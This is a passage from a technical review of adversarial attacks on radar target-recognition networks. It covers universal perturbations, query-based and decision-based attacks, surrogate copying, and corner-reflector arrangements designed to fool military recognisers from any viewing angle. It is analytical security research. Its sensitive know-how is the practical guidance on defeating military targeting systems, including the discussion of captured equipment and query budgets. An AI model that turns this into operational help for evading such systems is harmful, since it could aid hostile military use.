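"DF" stands for "dominant feature", a name based on an observation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared the class scores that a VGG19 network gave to an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two. With a universal perturbation aimed at a chosen class, the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost unrelated to those for the image. With an image-specific perturbation, the scores for the sum followed those for the image more closely. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, and that the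 images act as background noise.

If so, the attacker should be able to use other images as the background. On photographs, replacing ImageNet with the unrelated COCO collection lowered DF-UAP's fooling ratio from 94.3% to 92.2% on VGG-16 and from 90.1% to 79.9% on ResNet-152. The attacker had the network's weights in both cases, so this shows only that an attacker can compute the pattern without the original images.

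CosSim-UAP dispenses with labels. It makes the network's scores for the perturbed image point in a different direction from its scores for the clean one:

minimise f(x) · f(x + δ) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x + δ)‖).

*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* describes the aim as maximising this similarity. This must be a mistake, because maximising it would preserve the network's prediction. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) gives the same formula as a quantity to decrease.

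GD-UAP uses no images to compute its loss. The attacker feeds δ alone into the surrogate and makes every layer respond as strongly as possible:

maximise Σᵢ log ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂,

where lᵢ(δ) is the output of convolutional layer i. The idea is that these strong, meaningless responses will drown out the responses to the real object. The attacker still needs a trained surrogate, and therefore images to train it on.

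### A universal attack from simulated vehicles

Peng and colleagues tested all four algorithms in their 2022 paper. They trained eight architectures on SARSIM as surrogates and the same eight on MSTAR as victims. The SARSIM vehicles were two bulldozers, two cars, two Humvees, two tanks and two trucks. Each vehicle had 216 simulated images, covering 72 azimuths and three kinds of ground, at the same 17° depression angle as the MSTAR training set.

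The class lists therefore differed, and the simulated vehicles included no infantry fighting vehicle, howitzer or anti-aircraft gun. This matters less here than it would for an image-specific attack.

The test set had 1,000 MSTAR images, 100 per class, all of which the eight victim models had classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 16/255. Peng and colleagues used each algorithm to produce one pattern per surrogate, then tested each pattern on all eight victims. The table compares their results with the 2021 survey's white-box results on photographs, where the usual budget is 10/255.

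| Algorithm | VGG-16, photographs, white-box | ResNet-152, photographs, white-box | MSTAR, average over surrogates | MSTAR, best surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool-UAP | 78.3% | 84.0% | Failed | Failed |
| DF-UAP | 94.3% | 90.1% | 58.4% | 62.4% (MobileNetV2) |
| CosSim-UAP | 97.4% | 90.2% | 62.4% | 64.6% (MobileNetV2) |
| GD-UAP | 63.1% | 37.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% (VGG11) |

A single pattern that CosSim-UAP computed on a MobileNetV2 trained on simulated data fooled the victim models on an average of 64.6% of images. The rate rose with the perturbation budget, from 36.8% at 8/255 to 73.6% at 24/255 and 79.3% at 32/255.

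Peng and colleagues do not explain why DeepFool-UAP failed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that its perturbations can transfer between networks trained on the same photographs. But each step of the algorithm goes only just past the surrogate's class boundary, and the algorithm stops once it fools the surrogate often enough. The resulting perturbation may have little effect on a victim trained on different data. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness in image-specific attacks that search for the smallest change needed to fool a network.

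The choice of surrogate mattered little for CosSim-UAP. The best surrogate was only about two points better than the average one, a much smaller difference than Wan and colleagues found for image-specific attacks. Peng and colleagues observe that a victim's error rate depended mostly on the victim and the algorithm. This helps an attacker who cannot test surrogates. It may also mean that the victims were generally fragile, and that exploiting this required little knowledge of radar images.

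### How much would plain noise achieve?

The paper's appendix reports a check in which Peng and colleagues added random noise with the same limit per pixel to the same images and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives success rates at 16/255, with both universal patterns computed on MobileNetV2. For the last column, they added speckle to the perturbed images by multiplying the pixels by exponentially distributed noise.

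| Victim | Uniform noise | DF-UAP | CosSim-UAP | CosSim-UAP with added speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 72.9% | 76.6% | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 62.9% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 69.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.4% | 75.0% | 74.4% | 63.0% |
| AlexNet | 24.5% | 68.2% | 67.4% | 57.1% |
| VGG11 | 6.4% | 51.2% | 53.0% | 40.9% |
| ResNet50 | 2.6% | 67.0% | 69.2% | 46.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.2% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 24.9% |
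| A-ConvNet | 0.0% | 38.3% | 45.3% | 20.6% |
| Average | 26.7% | 62.4% | 64.6% | 49.3% |

Noise alone reached 27% on average, so the computed pattern accounts for about 36 of DF-UAP's 62 points. Results varied widely between victim networks. On ShuffleNetV2, DF-UAP did less than four points better than noise, and at 24/255 it did worse, with 82.2% against 85.1%. An attacker could use noise against this network without a surrogate, simulator or optimisation.

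The comparison also favours the attack, because the universal patterns are probably larger than the uniform noise. The noise is spread evenly between −ε and ε, so its root-mean-square size is ε/√3, or 58% of the limit. Peng and colleagues set Adam's learning rate to 0.1, and an early Adam step changes a pixel by about that much, which exceeds the limit of 0.063. Clipping would then leave most pixels at +ε or −ε.

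Uniform noise would need a limit of about 28/255 to match the root-mean-square size of such a pattern at 16/255. Noise fooled these victim models on an average of 37.8% of images at 24/255 and 45.8% at 32/255, so at 28/255 it would probably fool them on a little over 40%. The design of the pattern would then account for about 20 percentage points of the fooling rate, instead of 36.

The best evidence for the attack comes from VGG11, ResNet50, SqueezeNet and A-ConvNet, which noise at 16/255 fooled only 2% of the time on average. DF-UAP fooled these four networks 50% of the time. Even noise at 32/255, which is stronger than DF-UAP's pattern could be, fooled them only 14% of the time, so the arrangement of the pixels must matter.

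The noise control can't show which aspect of the arrangement matters. The pattern may exploit features that simulated and measured vehicles share, or any smooth or repetitive texture of the same strength might work as well. Peng and colleagues could have separated these explanations by testing a pattern computed on a network trained on photographs, or the same pattern with its pixels shuffled. If the pattern from the photograph-trained network worked as well, the simulated vehicles would have contributed nothing.

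Why some victim networks were so sensitive to noise is unclear. Under the linear estimate, random changes should mostly cancel, so these networks were probably reacting to the graininess itself. Their training included random crops but apparently no added noise. Peng and colleagues' later victim networks, trained on SAMPLE, almost never failed under noise of the same size, and universal attacks made from simulated images succeeded much less often against them.

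Adding speckle lowered CosSim-UAP's average success rate from 64.6% to 49.3% at 16/255, and from 36.8% to 19.9% at 8/255. The rate fell most, by 23 to 25 points, on ResNet50, SqueezeNet and A-ConvNet, where the attack depends on the perturbation's pattern as well as its strength. It fell by less than six points on ShuffleNetV2. Some of the remaining errors may come from the speckle itself, as there is no figure for speckle alone to rule this out.

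Smoothing the image with a median filter left the average attack success rate almost unchanged, at 64.2%, but narrowed the differences between the victim networks. The rate fell from 77.4% to 64.1% on ShuffleNetV2 and rose from 45.3% to 55.7% on A-ConvNet, so a defender can't assume that filtering will help. A median filter removes pixel-scale noise, which probably gives a noise-sensitive network some protection. It also blurs the vehicle, which may explain why A-ConvNet did worse.

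### The same vehicles fail almost every time

The average success rate says little about any particular vehicle. The table shows how often the CosSim-UAP pattern worked on each class at 16/255.

| Vehicle | Average over eight victims | Range across victims |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 howitzer | 97% | 86–100% |
| D7 bulldozer | 94% | 81–100% |
| BTR-60 transporter | 91% | 70–99% |
| ZIL-131 truck | 81% | 58–98% |
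| T-62 tank | 80% | 25–100% |
| BRDM-2 scout car | 76% | 44–95% |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 59% | 0–100% |
| BMP-2 fighting vehicle | 31% | 4–66% |
| BTR-70 transporter | 21% | 0–80% |
| T-72 tank | 16% | 0–100% |

An attacker hiding a 2S1 would nearly always succeed. One hiding a T-72 would nearly always fail, except against DenseNet121, which misclassified all 100 T-72 images. The other seven victim networks misclassified 4% of them on average. Networks tended to misclassify either nearly all of the ZSU-23-4 images or very few. VGG11 misclassified none, A-ConvNet two and SqueezeNet ten, while three other networks misclassified all of them. AlexNet's overall error rate is 14.4 percentage points higher than VGG11's, and the ZSU-23-4 accounts for 8.8 of those points.

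The errors are concentrated in a few labels, which Peng and colleagues call dominant. AlexNet misclassified 88 of the 100 ZSU-23-4 images, 62 as a T-72, 22 as a ZIL-131 and four as a BMP-2. BMP-2 was a dominant label for all eight victim models and T-72 for seven. This helps explain why those two vehicles are hard to hide, because the pattern pushes their images towards the correct class. The errors are also of doubtful practical value, because a truck misclassified as a BMP-2 or a T-72 becomes a more attractive target.

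Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw dominant labels with photographs too, and suggested that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. For radar, Peng and colleagues propose instead that the pattern activates false features, which combine with the vehicle's own features to support one of a few labels. If the pattern overpowered the vehicle's features, as the dominant-feature account suggests, every image should receive the same label.

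Both accounts may be correct, but at different perturbation budgets. A model that assigned every image the same label would be wrong on 90% of this test set, because each class supplies a tenth of the images. DenseNet121's error rate reached 89.3% at 24/255 and 90.0% at 32/255, as expected if the perturbation alone determined the label. At 16/255, the vehicle in the image still influenced the predicted label.

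Much of the class pattern probably comes from the victim networks. GD-UAP with a VGG11 surrogate and CosSim-UAP with a MobileNetV2 surrogate use different losses and networks, yet under both attacks the 2S1 was among the easiest vehicles to get misclassified, and most victims still recognised the T-72. Peng and colleagues do not break down the noise results by class. If noise also caused vehicles to be misclassified as BMP-2s and T-72s, the dominant labels would reflect how these networks respond to disturbed images in general.

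### A smaller pattern that stays with the vehicle

As with the attacks on SAMPLE, a pattern that covers the whole input no longer lines up if the recogniser crops its chip a few pixels to one side. Du, Bi and colleagues call this mismatch "perturbation offset" in *ULAN*. Their Universal Local Adversarial Network avoids it by perturbing only a square around the vehicle.

A generator turns random noise into a pattern of 44 × 44 pixels, a quarter of the 88 × 88 pixels that the victim receives. The attacker chooses where to place the pattern by tracing the decision of a second network, a VGG16, back through its layers to find the pixels that contributed most. The pattern is centred on those pixels, with a random shift of up to five pixels during training. The generator's loss rewards errors by the victim and penalises large perturbations, but there is no fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

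This attacker has much more access than the one in the 2022 study. The attacker can use the victim's weights while training the generator and, in the main experiments, all of the victim's training images. After training, the attacker no longer needs the victim. Du, Bi and colleagues call this semi-white-box.

They trained a separate generator for each of six victim models on MSTAR and compared ULAN with three generators that perturb the whole input. In the shifted test, they put each perturbed crop back into its 128 × 128 chip and took a new random crop. The table gives averages over the six models.

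| Generator | Any error, original crop | Any error, shifted crop | Chosen class, original crop | Chosen class, shifted crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAN, a quarter of the input | 79.7% | 79.1% | 84.9% | 81.1% |
| UAN, whole input | 84.8% | 62.0% | 91.4% | 47.5% |
| U-Net, whole input | 81.2% | 52.6% | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| ResNet generator, whole input | 75.5% | 52.3% | 85.4% | 45.4% |

ULAN was slightly weaker than the best whole-input attack on the original crop but far stronger on a shifted one. The small size of its pattern only partly explains its advantage on the shifted crop. When Du, Bi and colleagues enlarged the pattern to 88 × 88 pixels, more than 80% of ULAN's adversarial images still worked after a shift, because the generator's training had included incomplete patterns. The other generators might have done as well with the same training.

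With only 50 training images, five per class, ULAN's results stayed within five percentage points of those with the full set of 2,747. An attacker who has the victim's weights would therefore need little data. But these experiments don't test transfer, since each pattern was tested only on the network it was made for. Du, Bi and colleagues leave a fully black-box version to future work.

Two other projects tried to produce universal perturbations through the radar signal instead of in the image file. *SAR-GPA* (2022) uses a metasurface, an engineered surface whose reflections an operator can control electronically. It searches for the sequence of phase changes at the reflecting points that best reproduces an ordinary universal perturbation, which serves as a reference. The resulting interference deceived three recognition models. The attacker needs control of the surface and whatever access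 the reference perturbation required. Du, Bi and colleagues describe work by Xia and others that creates a universal perturbation by transmitting a two-dimensional jamming signal. Both approaches must handle the radar's changing view, a problem that adding a fixed pattern to finished images avoids.

### From many images to many networks

None of the four algorithms requires the perturbation to work on a second network. Averaging gradients over images removes what is specific to each image, but keeps anything specific to the surrogate that recurs across images. Whether universal perturbations also transfer between networks therefore has to be tested, and researchers have given conflicting answers.

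Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they worked across both images and networks. They computed one perturbation on each of six ImageNet networks, with a budget of 10/255, and tested it on the other five. On average, the perturbations fooled their own networks on 84% of photographs and the other networks on 52%. Transfer rates ranged from 39% to 74% and were highest between similar architectures, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), the data-free method's fooling rate dropped similarly, from 69% with access to the network to 45% without it.

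These figures don't show whether universality helps or hinders transfer, because they include no image-specific attack for comparison. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) states that universal perturbations have transferred better than image-specific ones in past experiments. Park, Wei and colleagues compared the two directly in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) and found the opposite.

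Researchers computed targeted universal and image-specific perturbations with PGD on a ResNet-18, using ten groups of ImageNet classes. They tested both kinds on a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, and on a VGG16. To make the comparison fair, they counted only images that had already fooled the first network. The image-specific perturbations transferred better for every target class.

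A second experiment suggests why. Park and colleagues perturbed each training image towards a randomly chosen class, relabelled it as that class and trained a new network on the result. The perturbation was the only clue to the new label, so the network could recognise ordinary images only if the perturbations contained real information about the classes. A network trained with image-specific perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for one trained with universal perturbations, which is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy also tended to fall as each perturbation had to work on more images, reaching 34.3% for 16 images and 19.1% for 256. Requiring a perturbation to work on many images seems to exclude many of the fragile patterns that networks have in common.

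The disagreement may come partly from the kind of attack. Park and colleagues needed the second network to give a particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted universal perturbation can succeed by pushing images into whichever label the victim network tends to predict. The comparison also depends on which image-specific attack is used. In Peng and colleagues' tests on SAMPLE, universal perturbations from a surrogate trained on measured images did nearly as well as plain PGD but much worse than the best image-specific attacks.

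Park and colleagues also found that image-specific perturbations did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept some of their effect. The whole-input generators in the ULAN experiments also lost much, but not all, of their success after a shift. For radar, a universal pattern may therefore be a better choice when the attacker can't place it exactly, even if it transfers less well under ideal conditions.

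Some recent methods are designed to produce a pattern that works across networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, argue that existing algorithms rely too much on one fixed set of weights and images. Their method changes both while it computes the perturbation, so the pattern has to work against a range of models and data. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses no training images, yet reaches an average fooling ratio of 70.1% on networks other than its surrogate, compared with 69.6% for the best earlier data-free method it was tested against.

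*Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack for DNN-Based Models of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Transferable Universal Adversarial Network (TUAN) for radar. Like TAN, it trains a generator against an attenuator, but it produces one perturbation for all images. The attacker has no access to the victim model and may have only a small set of radar images. Wan, Liu and colleagues report higher black-box success rates and less visible perturbations than recent universal attacks, for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

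The 2022 experiment remains the most direct radar test of whether one perturbation works across both images and networks, because it tested a single pattern, made using one surrogate trained on simulated data, against eight victim networks trained on measured data. Its best evidence that the networks share a learned weakness comes from the victims that resisted noise, such as A-ConvNet.

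## How much does it help to query the recogniser a limited number of times?

An attacker who can send images to the victim model and read its answers can correct a poor perturbation before using it, whereas one who relies on transfer, with or without a universal pattern, learns whether the perturbation works only by using it. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which proposes a defence against query-based attacks, divides them into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the probability of every class, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. In computer vision, either kind usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries per image.

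### Estimating a gradient from probabilities

An attacker who sees the probabilities can calculate the victim's loss, L = −log p(y), for any image they send. To find how the loss depends on pixel i, they brighten that pixel by a small amount h, darken it by the same amount, and compare the two answers:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is an image with the value 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per pixel. Many SAR networks take an input of 88 × 88 pixels, or 7,744 in all, so one estimate of the whole gradient takes 15,488 queries. Ten steps of PGD would take 154,880, because the gradient changes at each step.

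The price may matter less than the number of requests. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives Google's charge at the time as $1.50 per 1,000 images, so one full estimate would have cost about $23. A service that rounds its probabilities would also hide small changes in the loss. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.01, changing that pixel by one grey level changes the loss by only 0.00004.

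Changing all the pixels at once is more efficient. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Optimization for Real-World Adversarial Attacks for Diverse Compute Platforms*, use a standard estimate of this kind. The attacker draws a random direction u of length 1, moves the image a distance r along it, and computes

ĝ = u · [L(x + r·u) − L(x)] / r.

Each direction takes one query, and all the directions share one additional query for L(x). One direction reveals very little, but the attacker can add up the estimates from many. If the k directions are perpendicular to one another, the cosine similarity between the sum and the true gradient is about √(k/d), where d is the number of pixels. For an 88 × 88 chip this is √k/88, or 0.10 for 77 directions, 0.25 for 484 and 0.50 for 1,936.

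The similarity is also roughly the fraction of the white-box gain that the attacker obtains, as it was for transfer between networks. Suppose again that the victim's gradient has a magnitude of 0.01 at every pixel. The white-box attack then raises the loss on the smaller chip by 4.9 with a budget of 16/255. With about 485 queries, the attacker obtains a quarter of that gain, which lowers the probability of the true class from 95% to 28%.

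### Searching fewer dimensions, or starting from a surrogate

The attacker can also reduce d, for example by changing all the pixels in each 4 × 4 block together. The chip then has 484 adjustable values instead of 7,744, and the two-sided estimate takes 968 queries. This restriction helps only if the coarse patterns contain more of the victim's gradient than 484 random directions would.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* describes SimBA, which tries one direction at a time, adding or subtracting a fixed step and keeping the change if the probability of the true class falls. A variant uses only smooth, low-frequency patterns. On ImageNet photographs, the success rates of both versions rose much faster per query than that of an earlier attack based on gradient estimates. *A Black-Box Query Adversarial Attack Method for Signal Detection Networks*, which deals with radio signals rather than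 radar images, perturbs only the strongest components of the signal. This was more effective than searching all the components with the same number of queries.

If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of S to the victim's, then by the formula above it is as useful as querying about S²d random directions, which is 77 queries at S = 0.1 and about 700 at S = 0.3. The attacker can also test the surrogate's direction along with k random ones and reach a similarity of about √(S² + k/d). A few dozen queries would therefore noticeably improve on a poor surrogate but add very little to a good one.

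Ye and colleagues combine surrogate gradients and queries differently. Their attack averages the surrogate's gradients at several randomly shifted copies of the image, and uses queries to choose the shifts. If a shift lowers the victim's loss, the attacker reverses the sign of some of the shift's elements before using it. On ImageNet, this improved transfer in most cases, by up to 21.99%.

### When the victim returns only a label

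The label changes only when the image crosses a class boundary, so small changes to an ordinary image usually give the attacker no information. A decision-based attacker therefore starts from an image that the victim already misclassifies and works back towards the original. The early Boundary Attack tries random moves and rejects any that make the victim classify the image correctly. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) also uses information from the rejected moves. It finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one, which takes eight queries to get within 1/256 of the starting distance. It then tries k random directions from the boundary, adding together those that lead to a wrong label and subtracting those that do not.

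Close to a nearly flat decision boundary, an attacker who sees only the predicted class needs only about 1.6 times as many random directions as one who sees exact probabilities. With k directions in d dimensions, the signed sum of the directions has a similarity to the gradient of about √(2k/πd). Most of the extra queries are needed because the attack starts far outside the perturbation limit. *QAIR* (2021) tested three decision-based attacks against networks that search for similar photographs. After 10,000 queries each, the largest change to a pixel was usually still well over the limit.

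Starting from a perturbation computed on a surrogate model greatly reduces the number of queries an attack needs. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that reaching a chosen class with labels alone usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries. It used a surrogate's perturbation as the first guess for the Sign Flip Attack, a label-only method, against an ImageNet ResNet-50 at 16/255. This reduced the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, which suggests that the transferred perturbation had nearly worked on many of them already. These figures imply that the other half needed about 4,700 queries on average.

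### Searches on radar images

These numbers all come from outside SAR. Most of the radar experiments use differential evolution, a search method that *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) applied to photographs. The attacker keeps a population of candidate perturbations, mixes them to produce new ones, and replaces an old candidate whenever the new one produced from it does better. Each new candidate takes one query, so 50 candidates over 100 generations would take 5,000 queries. The method needs the victim's probabilities but no gradient, so in principle it could be used against a template matcher such as Sandia's.

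*An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attacks six networks trained on MSTAR. The search adjusts the strength, extent, phases and position of a simulated jamming signal, forms a new image from the altered echoes and queries the network with it. It stops when the network misclassifies the image or the number of queries reaches a fixed maximum. The table compares its success rate with that of Square Attack, a score-based random search from computer vision.

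| Victim | Jamming search | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAR-CNN | 99.4% | 83.8% |
| VGG19 | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| ResNet50 | 92.2% | 81.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| Swin transformer | 71.3% | 89.1% |
| Average | 90.2% | 87.1% |

The averages here are recalculated from the individual results. Zhou and colleagues report averages of 90.88% and 84.14%, which would make their advantage more than twice as large. The two attacks change the image in different ways, since the search limits the jamming signal's parameters rather than the change to each pixel. A success rate at the end of a search doesn't show how many queries a typical image needed.

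Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Optimization Method in the Frequency Domain*, reduce the search much further by changing a single frequency component of the image, which adds a faint texture across the whole chip. They use an evolutionary search to choose only four numbers: the component's two coordinates and the real and imaginary parts of its new value. The goal is to lower the victim model's confidence in the true class while keeping the image similar to the original.

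Liu and colleagues' attack fooled VGG16 and A-ConvNet on all four MSTAR images tested, and three YOLO networks in 8 of 12 cases. With 10,000 iterations each, Square Attack fooled VGG16 and A-ConvNet in six of eight cases, and SimBA fooled them in five. Four images are too few to rank the methods. Liu and colleagues' search covers only four numbers, so it should take few queries, but they do not count how many it used.

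Other studies restrict the search to part of the chip. In *Local Aggregative Attack on SAR Image Classification Models*, Du, Bi and colleagues (2022) separate the vehicle from the background by brightness and search for small changes in a chosen region. They report a high success rate and some transfer between models. In *Attention Heat Map-Based Black-Box Local Adversarial Attack*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) first map which areas most affect the recogniser's decision. On MSTAR, their attack beat existing ones by 0.63% to 33.59%, with a perturbation ratio as low as 0.23%, or about 38 pixels if the ratio is a share of a 128 × 128 chip. But the mapping method needs the network's weights, because it traces a decision back through the layers, so an attacker who can only query the victim would have to make the map on a surrogate.

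*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* searches over the positions and strengths of scattering centres and averaged only 35.81% across ten networks. Its rate may be lower because it works under stricter limits, changing few pixels and keeping their brightness within what the radar could record.

Attacks that change few pixels can work without queries. *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator using a network's gradients. The generator lowers recognition rates to below 13% by changing fewer than eight pixels. It takes 2.5 milliseconds, which is at least 30 times faster than existing sparse attacks on SAR.

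We found no decision-based attack on a SAR target recogniser and no measurement of how success rises with the number of queries, though either may exist. The radar results above show that a search guided by probabilities can succeed, but not what an attacker could achieve with 10 or 100 queries.

### Queries to one's own network

Zhou and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, trained the victim models themselves and could query them freely. An attacker without access to the victim could run the same search on a surrogate, which would need only computing time, but this would be a transfer attack however many times the search queried the surrogate. Zhou and colleagues also tested transfer, and images made for one network fooled others at rates of up to 75.57%.

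An attacker with a surrogate already has its gradients, so a search is useful mainly when another step in the attack has none. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) changes how strongly parts of a vehicle reflect in RaySAR, a radar simulator through which gradients cannot pass. It estimates the missing gradients with the finite-difference method described above, making small changes to the reflection parameters and rerunning the simulator. Every evaluation runs on the attacker's own computer and gives no information about the fielded recogniser.

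### Training a copy from the answers

Queries can also improve the surrogate itself. The attacker sends a set of images to the victim, records the answers and trains a network to reproduce them. With probabilities, the usual loss for each image is

Σ p_v(c) · log[p_v(c) / p_s(c)],

summed over the classes c, where p_v is the victim's probability and p_s the surrogate's. With labels only, the attacker trains on the victim's labels as if they were the true ones. Labelling a set as large as the standard MSTAR training set would take 2,747 queries.

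Copying the recogniser takes a fixed number of queries, however many images are attacked. If a copy took 10,000 queries and a direct attack took 2,350 per image, the copy would need fewer queries in total from the fifth image onwards. The attacker can also finish querying long before the attack, then compute perturbations for images the recogniser has never processed.

*QAIR* tested imitation on photographs. The attacker uses an image search system's results to build a copy of it, then computes perturbations with the copy. The attack was about as effective as the decision-based attacks and needed far fewer queries.

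None of the radar studies discussed so far trains its surrogate on a victim's outputs, so they don't show how well this would work. The surrogate would have to match the victim's gradients as well as its outputs. In the experiments on SAMPLE, the surrogate that classified measured images best was the worst one for attacks. The choice of query images also matters, because an attacker with only simulated chips would learn how the victim classifies those chips, which may lie near different parts of its class boundaries than measured chips do.

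### Who could obtain answers?

Peng and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot query a military recogniser, which is sound for an outsider facing a recogniser on board an aircraft. The operator has no reason to share its output with the people under observation. At most, they might infer the output from whether the aircraft turned back or a strike followed, which is less reliable than seeing the label.

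The assumption is weaker for commercial image analysis. A company that finds ships or vehicles in radar images returns results to paying customers, and an opponent could be a customer or act through one. If the service accepts uploaded images, the attacker can run any of the methods above within the service's request limits. Submitting thousands of nearly identical chips would look suspicious, which favours attacks that start from a surrogate and need few queries.

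If the service analyses only images from its own satellites, the attacker has to change the scene and wait for the next pass. *FACTUAL* (2024) notes that the imaging system sits inside the moving platform, which makes it hard to add perturbations to its images directly. At one pass a day, 12 queries would take almost two weeks and 484 would take 16 months. Speckle and viewing angle would also change between passes, and these changes could easily hide the small differences that a gradient estimate depends on.

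An insider could query the real system, but could probably do more damage by copying its weights or training images. An attacker who has the weights does not need to query the system.

Captured or exported equipment is the most plausible source of unlimited queries to a military recogniser, because its new owner can run it freely. If they can also read its memory, they can mount a white-box attack, so they don't need queries. Queries matter when the weights are encrypted but the device still works. Even then, the device may accept only raw echoes and return only a label. The opponent may also have retrained the recogniser since losing the equipment. A perturbation tuned on the captured version would then have to transfer to the new one, although the two would probably be more alike than networks trained independently.

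## Do attacks still transfer when the viewing angle is unknown and the scene itself must be changed?

Most of the attacks described so far change the pixel values in an image file. An outsider can't do this, because the radar's processor makes the file from the echoes and passes it to the recogniser, sometimes on the same aircraft. An outsider can only alter what the radar receives, by changing how the vehicle reflects radar waves, placing objects near it or transmitting a signal.

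*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) defines a physical attack as one that still misleads the network after the victim's own sensor has imaged the scene. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) objects that many attacks change radar images without regard to whether anyone could produce the change on the ground.

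### Fewer controls and a second unknown

An attacker who changes the scene on the ground has far fewer controls than one who edits an image chip and can set every pixel separately. The radar's processing spreads some of the energy from a single reflecting object into neighbouring pixels. The main study discussed below describes the whole perturbation with 13 numbers.

Results for digital attacks are therefore a poor guide to physical ones. A digital perturbation exploits slight agreement between two networks' gradients over thousands of pixels. A few reflectors can't do this, but each can change the image by much more than 16 grey levels.

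An attacker who places objects on the ground also has to deal with the collection geometry, meaning the azimuth and depression angle from which the radar views the vehicle. These angles are already fixed in a finished chip, but on the ground the same arrangement of objects produces a different image from each side. If the azimuth changes by 10°, a point on the hull 3 m from the vehicle's centre moves by about half a metre in the image, which is more than MSTAR's resolution of 0.3 m.

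Looking up orbits narrows the viewing angle to one only if there is just one satellite to consider. Lemeire and colleagues note that in mid-2025 the commercial operator ICEYE had 48 radar satellites and its competitor Capella Space had 7. Radar can also be carried by aircraft, whose routes are harder to predict than orbits.

Most earlier attacks based on radar physics did not address this problem. The scattering-model attack by Peng and colleagues adds simulated scatterers to an MSTAR image. Averaged over eight networks, it succeeded 53.7% of the time with one scatterer, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. But Lemeire and colleagues point out that this attack and several later ones were optimised and tested at a single viewing angle. They add that some of the scatterers in Peng's attack lie in the vehicle's shadow, where nothing can reflect the radar's signal. Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024),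 in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, call such attacks "pseudo-physical" because they apply the physics of scattering to a finished image rather than to the process that forms it.

### One arrangement for every side

SAIPAS, the attack that Lemeire and colleagues first posted in 2025 and have since revised, is designed for an unknown viewing angle. The attacker places a few passive corner reflectors, which return a strong echo, on and around the vehicle. The arrangement Θ has to work from every side, so the attacker chooses it to

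maximise (1/N) Σₙ L(f(xₙ + rₙ(Θ)), y),

where xₙ is the chip recorded from the n-th viewing angle and rₙ(Θ) is the simulated image of the reflectors from that angle. DF-UAP, one of the universal attacks described earlier, maximises a similar average. But it adds the same pattern to every image, whereas rₙ changes with the angle, as a real object's echo would.

To compute rₙ, Lemeire and colleagues simulate how the radar's pulses reflect and how the echoes are received and focused into an image. They add the result to a measured MSTAR chip. Differential evolution, the search method used in most of the radar query attacks, then adjusts the arrangement. In the main experiments, the attacker targets A-ConvNet and can run the network freely.

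| Reflectors | Views used to choose the arrangement | Views used to test it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Many, from all sides | All sides | 69.1% |
| 4, placed at random | None | All sides | 7.4% |
| 3 | Many, from all sides | All sides | 40.7% |
| 8 | Many, from all sides | All sides | 82.2% |
| 4 | 90° apart in azimuth | All sides | 37.0% |
| 1 | One | All within 45° of that view | 47.3% |
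| 1 | One | That same view | 99.2% |

The random arrangements covered the same range of angles as the optimised ones, so the comparison shows that placing bright objects near the vehicle is not enough to mislead the network. This control is more convincing than the one for the universal attack built from simulated vehicles, where plain noise alone fooled the victim models 27% of the time.

The 99.2% applies to an attacker who knows the angle exactly, but it comes from testing each arrangement on the same image used to choose it. The search can therefore almost always find a solution for one image, but this result doesn't measure how well that solution would work on a second image taken from nearly the same angle, with different speckle.

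The last two rows show that a reflector placed for a single view succeeded less than half as often when the angle could differ by up to 45°. Optimising over many views recovered part of the loss. In the 2025 version, spacing these views 10° apart was enough for the arrangements to work almost as well at the angles in between. Lemeire and colleagues explain that a small change in azimuth mostly rotates the image, and that they had trained their networks to tolerate small rotations. A network trained this way classifies a target much the same at neighbouring angles, even if the classification is wrong.

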